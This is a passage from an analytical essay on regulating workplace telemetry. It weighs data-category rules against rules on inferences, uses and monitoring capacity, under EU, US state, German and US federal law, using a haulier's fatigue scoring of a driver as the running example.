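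Critics can answer that the searches went on for about a decade despite the statute, and that the case depended on an exception for ongoing investigations. The data fell under the rule because of its category, but whether the company could release it depended on the purpose of each request. The category also had little to do with how sensitive the data was. It covered what a particular kind of company knew about its customers, much as a doctor's duty of confidence covers a patient's dull remarks as well as the embarrassing ones. The order also left the electricity company free to look for the same patterns for its own purposes, a gap that critics would expect when a rule is based on data category.

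The case therefore supports a category rule that controls data sharing, combined with a purpose test. It does not support exempting data because of its category, and the critics' evidence is stronger on that point.

### A law of everything

One response to data categories that miss revealing information is to widen them until they miss nothing. Purtova argued in 2018 that, in the EU, almost any reading from a street or building that adjusts itself to the people in it could then count as information relating to a person. Technology makes people easier to identify, sensors turn more of the world into data, and even a slight effect on someone can be enough to make information relate to them.

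Purtova argues that weather readings can plausibly count as personal data, depending on how they are used. The Dutch city of Eindhoven set up a project on a street of bars troubled by vandalism. If such a project uses rainfall and temperature to predict trouble and influence how visitors behave, the readings relate to the visitors because of the purpose they are used for.

Purtova objects to applying the GDPR's full set of duties, including continuing risk assessment and proof of compliance, to nearly every reading. Organisations would then buy certificates and checklists that look like compliance, and regulators would enforce the law only where they had time. The law would therefore offer little protection despite its broad scope.

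Barczentewicz has since used the phrase "law of everything" to criticise regulators who read the GDPR broadly. Purtova, by contrast, welcomed the broad definition of personal data for the time being and warned against a narrower one. Purtova thought it made little sense to exempt a database because its owner lacked the means to identify people if those means were "just a few transactions away". The Court of Justice has since moved somewhat towards the narrower view in *EDPS v SRB*.

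That shift also weakens the prediction. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023) argues that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless, and the total for a substation serving fifty homes is a fair example of data that falls outside it for most holders. A broad definition can also carry lighter duties where the risk is low. The GDPR already does this to a degree, for instance by requiring a full impact assessment only for riskier processing. Purtova answers that graded duties need boundaries between the grades, and that these are as difficult to draw as the definition of personal data.

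In 2018 Purtova favoured dropping personal data as the test and requiring at least an assessment of the likely impact of any automated processing of information. Purtova and Newell go further in *Against Data Fixation* (2025), arguing that treating digital problems as data problems often misdescribes how the harm comes about and discourages reform of older fields such as consumer and labour law. They distinguish harms that work through the meaning of information from harms that don't depend on meaning. If the 1.25-second scanner indicator made people work at an unhealthy pace, a labour-law limit on the pace would address that directly, whether or not the scans were personal data.

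### The version that survives

Much of the original argument against regulating by data category is too strong. Rules based on categories limit what anyone can learn when they keep readings coarse or prevent collection. Inferences about personal behaviour from telemetry are often poor, and general-purpose models have not yet made most telemetry easy for a novice to interpret. Even so, a category label should not be treated as proof that data is safe.

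The remaining argument against regulating by data category is about exemptions. People label a dataset non-personal, or not sensitive, based on the methods and other data known at the time. Later, methods improve, new data such as a roster or a bill becomes available, and the dataset passes to someone with better records. The label may also never have covered the people affected by predictions about a group. A rule that relies on the label alone will therefore exempt some harmful uses, even if the inferences are weak and only experts can make them.

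The same reasoning doesn't count against a category rule that forbids collecting or sharing data. When such a rule covers harmless data, the result is paperwork, lost research or a less efficient factory. These burdens are sometimes large, but the affected organisation knows about them and can ask for an exception, whereas a driver whose truck slows down because of a pattern in other people's logs may not know there is anything to ask about.

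## Rules aimed at inferences, uses and monitoring capacity

Instead of relying on data labels, lawmakers can write rules about the personal facts that someone infers, the use of those inferences, or any device capable of monitoring people. Suppose a haulier collects steering and braking data from its lorries. Software in the office scores how tired or stressed each driver seems, and a manager uses the scores to assign the better-paid night routes. One driver, Eva, loses her night routes. Whether a rule helps her depends on its wording and on whether anyone can find out about the score.

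### Fatigue in steering data

Vehicles already infer driver fatigue from steering. EU law has required a drowsiness warning in new types of car, van, lorry and bus since July 2022 and in all new ones since July 2024, according to the European Commission (2021). Only vehicles with a top speed of 70 km/h or less are exempt. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (European Commission, 2021) sets the technical rules. A system may look for fewer small steering corrections combined with more large, fast ones, or for a vehicle that wanders within its lane. It must warn drivers by the time they reach level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, meaning they are sleepy and making some effort to stay awake.

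The pass mark for drowsiness detection systems is low. Manufacturers test the system on at least ten people, who typically rate their own sleepiness every five minutes. The system can pass if it detects more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or 35% in tests on an open road. The criteria set no limit on false alarms, although manufacturers must design the system to minimise errors. The Commission chose an attainable level because the measurement is indirect and the technology is immature.

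That level is reasonable for a warning light, since a needless warning only briefly irritates the driver, but the software's flags would be poor evidence against Eva. Suppose drivers are drowsy in 5% of half-hour periods, and the software flags 40% of those periods and 2% of the others. About half of its flags would be wrong. The software would also miss most drowsy periods, so a clean record would not show that a driver had been alert.

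EU law tries to keep the inference inside the cab. The warning system must work without biometric information, such as face recognition, and must operate in a closed loop, keeping only the data it needs. Vehicle safety law also forbids giving this data to third parties and requires that it be deleted immediately. These limits do not cover the steering signal, which also travels along the CAN bus, where a haulier's plug-in device can read it. If the manufacturer collects the signal, the haulier can also request it under the Data Act. The haulier can then run its own fatigue software on the signal.

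### Finding out about an inference

A rule about Eva's score can help only if somebody discovers the score. When a company sells location data, the buyer may keep a copy or tell someone. But a haulier can calculate a score on its own computer without involving anyone else, and delete it once the manager has read it. A manager could also paste a week of readings into a general-purpose chatbot and ask which drivers seem worn out, leaving no record except the chat history.

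Outsiders can look for a pattern in the company's decisions, but that is hard without the software's scores. Suppose the software marks 50 drivers as tired and 50 as alert, and 15 of the tired group lose a night route, against five of the others. The standard deviation of this gap from chance alone is about four drivers, so a gap of ten would look suspicious to anyone who knew the scores. A trade union could collect the drivers' steering records and calculate its own scores. But if these matched the company's for only three quarters of the drivers in each group, the expected gap would halve to five, which could easily be chance.

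Several of the better-known cases became public because data left the company or insiders complained. Drivers could request their files from a data broker and see what General Motors had sold, and French inspectors visited Amazon's warehouses after press reports.

Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, drew on reports by experts in ten EU countries and concluded that authorities generally underenforce data protection at work. Most cases concerned older kinds of monitoring, such as cameras, work email and GPS tracking of company vehicles. Only a handful concerned software that manages workers, although a 2024 survey found that such software influences the work of 42% of EU workers. Although the small number of cases could mean that breaches are rare, the researchers suspect widespread non-compliance. They cite a survey in which 69% of employers said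 their systems processed no personal data about workers, which Gaudio and Nogarede think is very unlikely. An employer who believes this won't apply the GDPR to a fatigue score or mention the score when a driver asks for their data. Many regulators don't record how many complaints concern the workplace, so the scale of the problem is hard to establish.

### Laws that cover the inferred fact

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects information about a person's physical or mental health. The definitions in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* include information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by any method, including machine learning. They also count inferring health data as collecting it, so a company that infers a health condition generally needs consent unless it is providing something the person asked for. The Washington State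 Attorney General's Office's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* gives the example of a retailer that assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases.

Under this definition, steering data becomes health data only when a company uses it to link a person to a health condition. A tyre maker that uses the same data to study wear has no extra duties, so the definition places little burden on harmless industrial uses. A fatigue score would probably count as health data, because the Act's list includes symptoms and bodily functions.

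But the Act would not protect Eva, because its definition of a consumer excludes anyone "acting in an employment context". The Act would apply if an insurer drew the same inference from her private car's data. It also exempts government agencies, so a publicly owned electricity company could probably infer illness from a load profile without breaching it.

Unusually for an American privacy law, the Act lets individuals sue as well as the attorney general. But the first private suit, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, which is easier to trace than a score kept inside a company.

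California's general privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of someone's behaviour, abilities or psychological tendencies, among other traits. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that companies must include these inferences when people request their data, even those they generated themselves. They do not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the method they used. The law has fully covered employees since 2023, so Eva could request her score from a Californian haulier large enough to be covered. If the haulier left the score out of its response, she would struggle to prove it existed.

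California's case against the health website Healthline shows that data is easier to investigate when it leaves a company. In 2025 Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle the attorney general's claims, including that it had given advertisers article titles suggesting that a reader had a particular diagnosis. Anyone with the right tools can observe a website sending data to advertisers, which isn't possible when a haulier scores its drivers internally.

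The EU's Court of Justice took a broader approach in Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people in public positions to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, which, like health, the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. The Court held that publishing data from which someone could deduce such a fact counts as processing sensitive data.

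Later judgments strengthened this approach. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company wanted it. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer may be buying for someone else, so uncertainty about whom the data describes is not a complete defence.

Taken literally, these rulings could make steering data health data as soon as the haulier collects it, if the data can reveal a sleep disorder. The haulier would then need one of a short list of legal grounds, and Eva's consent would be a weak one because employees can't easily refuse. An inspector would need to find only the steering records, not the score. But a haulier that uses the records only to schedule brake repairs would face the same requirements, and Solove's objection that nearly all personal data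 becomes sensitive would apply.

It is unclear whether the Court would go that far. A partner's name is much better evidence of sexual orientation than steering data is of a sleep disorder, and tiredness after one short night may not count as information about health.

### The AI Act's rules on monitoring workers

The EU's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III lists these purposes, which include making decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to individual behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The kind of data makes no difference to this classification, so the haulier's software would be high-risk whether it used steering signals or a camera. Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt unless they profile people. Profiling means evaluating people by automated processing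 of personal data, so whether the data is personal still matters to a small extent.

A provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, must document it, test its accuracy and build in automatic logging. An employer that uses the system must keep the logs for at least six months, assign someone to oversee it, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using it. These duties address the detection problem because Eva would know that the software existed and an inspector would have logs to read.

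These rules work only if the company recognises that its system is high-risk. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for rating drivers takes on the provider's duties, and few managers are likely to realise this. The chatbot's original provider need not help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

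- 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, including worker monitoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of its fatigue software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to other hauliers without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

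The 2026 amendments also move machinery law to the part of the Act's product list where most duties for high-risk products do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The laws on cars and lorries were already in that part of the list. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger people.

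As worded, the machinery exception does not cover worker monitoring. It applies to AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, whereas software that scores an excavator operator's work is high-risk because of its purpose. Software that stops the excavator when the operator nods off would normally fall under the machinery rules. A product that does both is harder to classify, especially since the provider defines its intended purpose and may list only safety.

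A purpose-based rule puts little burden on ordinary industrial uses. A haulier that predicts brake wear has none of the high-risk duties, while one that scores drivers for safety training probably has all of them. The start date is a year away, so there is no enforcement record yet. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can already request documents from the AI Act's national supervisors, but those documents may not have been written.

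### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. The ban does not mention any type of data, but the Guidelines limit it this way because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system refers to biometric data. The Guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly.

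The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's definition, it does not require that the data could identify someone uniquely. The guidelines include typing rhythm, posture and movement. The table applies the Commission's reading to an employer that has no medical or safety reason for the inference.

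| Inference about a worker | Source | Banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Stress or anger | Facial expression | Yes |
| Stress or anger | Typing rhythm | Yes |
| Stress or anger | Wording of messages | No |
| Stress or anger | Steering and braking | Unclear |
| Fatigue | Any of these | No |

The best argument for treating steering data as biometric data is that steering involves hand movements during a task, as typing does, and experiments have found it distinctive enough to help tell drivers apart. But the CAN bus records the angle of a wheel, which also depends on the road and the wind. Biometric data must also be personal data, so if nobody can identify the driver, as with a shared forklift without logins, the readings might escape the ban even if the software detected stress perfectly.

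Fatigue is outside the ban because the Act treats it as a physical state, like pain. Its preamble mentions systems that detect tired drivers to prevent accidents. The label on the output therefore matters, because fewer small corrections and more sudden ones might suggest a tired driver or a worried one, so a supplier could call the same number a fatigue score or a stress score. The guidelines warn against evading the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The same logic should apply to calling an emotion fatigue, but an inspector would have to show what the software measures.

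The European Commission also reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. In its view, general monitoring of stress is not a safety measure, and an employer may not measure workers' anxiety or boredom unless these create a specific danger, for example when workers operate dangerous machines. Even then, the employer may not use the results to assess performance. On this reading, the haulier might be allowed to alert Eva that she seemed dangerously stressed, but not to count the alert against her.

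The Platform Work Directive, another EU law, forbids platforms to process personal data, whether or not it is biometric, to infer the health or the emotional or psychological state of people who work through them. Governments had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. A courier managed by a delivery app could therefore have protection that Eva lacks. Gaudio and Nogarede note that the directive's rules on managing by software do not extend to ordinary employees.

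Authorities have been able to fine companies for breaching the emotion ban only since August 2025, but older law can already apply to some of these inferences. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints under the GDPR for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. Investigators in that case could examine the recordings and the software's results. The ban should place little burden on industry, since few machines need data on their operators' emotions, though suppliers of safety systems have to document why their systems measure alertness rather than mood.

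### German works councils

German law acts at an earlier stage, as section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to" monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to cover any device objectively suited to such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A 1975 decision concerned recorders on production machines that logged when the machines ran and stopped, much like the log of press 7.

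The haulier would need its works council's agreement before fitting the plug-in devices if their data could be linked to drivers. The council would not have to prove that anyone had calculated a fatigue score. It could agree on condition that mechanics receive braking data without driver codes, the company deletes detailed readings after a week, and fatigue alerts are not sent outside the cab. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with an independent chair decides, so the council can delay a device but can't always block it.

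The rule requires a link to individual employees, so it does not cover a vibration sensor on an unstaffed pump. The court held in 1986 that a group's data can be enough if the group is small and the pressure of monitoring passes to its members. Data from the cell that Amira, Ben and Carla share might qualify if their pay depended on its joint output.

Works councils are also better placed than an outside regulator to notice a breach, because their members work on the site, hear colleagues' complaints and can demand information from the employer. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert to assess AI, and the employer pays. If a company introduces a monitoring device without the council's agreement, the council can ask a court to stop its use. The rule therefore has a long enforcement record, unlike the AI Act's duties.

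Still, a manager who secretly pastes data collected under an agreement into a chatbot may escape notice. Employers can also sometimes use data obtained in breach of the rules against a worker. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court allowed an employer to rely on openly recorded video in a dismissal case even if the recording had broken data protection law. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, and small firms are much less likely to have one than large firms, so a driver at a small haulier would probably not have this protection.

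This approach burdens harmless uses because almost any software that records who did what can monitor people. In a 2018 dispute about recording attendance in a spreadsheet, the court refused to exempt minor cases. An employer may therefore have to negotiate over a maintenance system that nobody wants to use for monitoring. Companies can reduce the resulting delay with a framework agreement that sets standard terms for all new software.

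### The US rule on bulk data transfers

A rule based on categories of data can also remain effective as inference methods improve if it does not exempt de-identified data. For example, the US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data restricts transfers to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people linked to them. The rule covers six kinds of data, including health, financial, biometric and precise location data. It applies above set volumes, even if the seller has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted the data, because the government believes a hostile state may have the auxiliary data and computing power to undo these protections.

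The thresholds are 1,000 US devices for precise location and 10,000 people for health data, counted over twelve months. If the haulier were American and sold the coordinates of 1,200 lorries to a Chinese data company, the rule would forbid the sale even if names and number plates were removed. Fatigue scores might count as health data, but only a much larger fleet would reach that threshold. The rule would not protect Eva, because it restricts transfers abroad and does not stop her employer from analysing the same data at home.

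Transfers are easier to detect than inferences because they usually involve a contract, a payment and network traffic. Companies that make restricted deals, such as hiring a covered supplier to handle the data, must meet security requirements. Since October 2025 they have also had to check and audit those deals. Deliberate breaches can bring criminal penalties. The rule is too new for its enforcement record to show much about how well it works.

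The rule can burden companies with no interest in people's behaviour. A tractor maker that sends location data from 1,500 American tractors to a Chinese engineering supplier, to find out why parts fail in certain soils, may have to redesign the project. It could remove the coordinates and send only speed and steering data, which the rule does not list. That would be a sensible precaution for the soil study, but if the vehicles were on public roads, a buyer might be able to reconstruct their routes from the speed and steering data.
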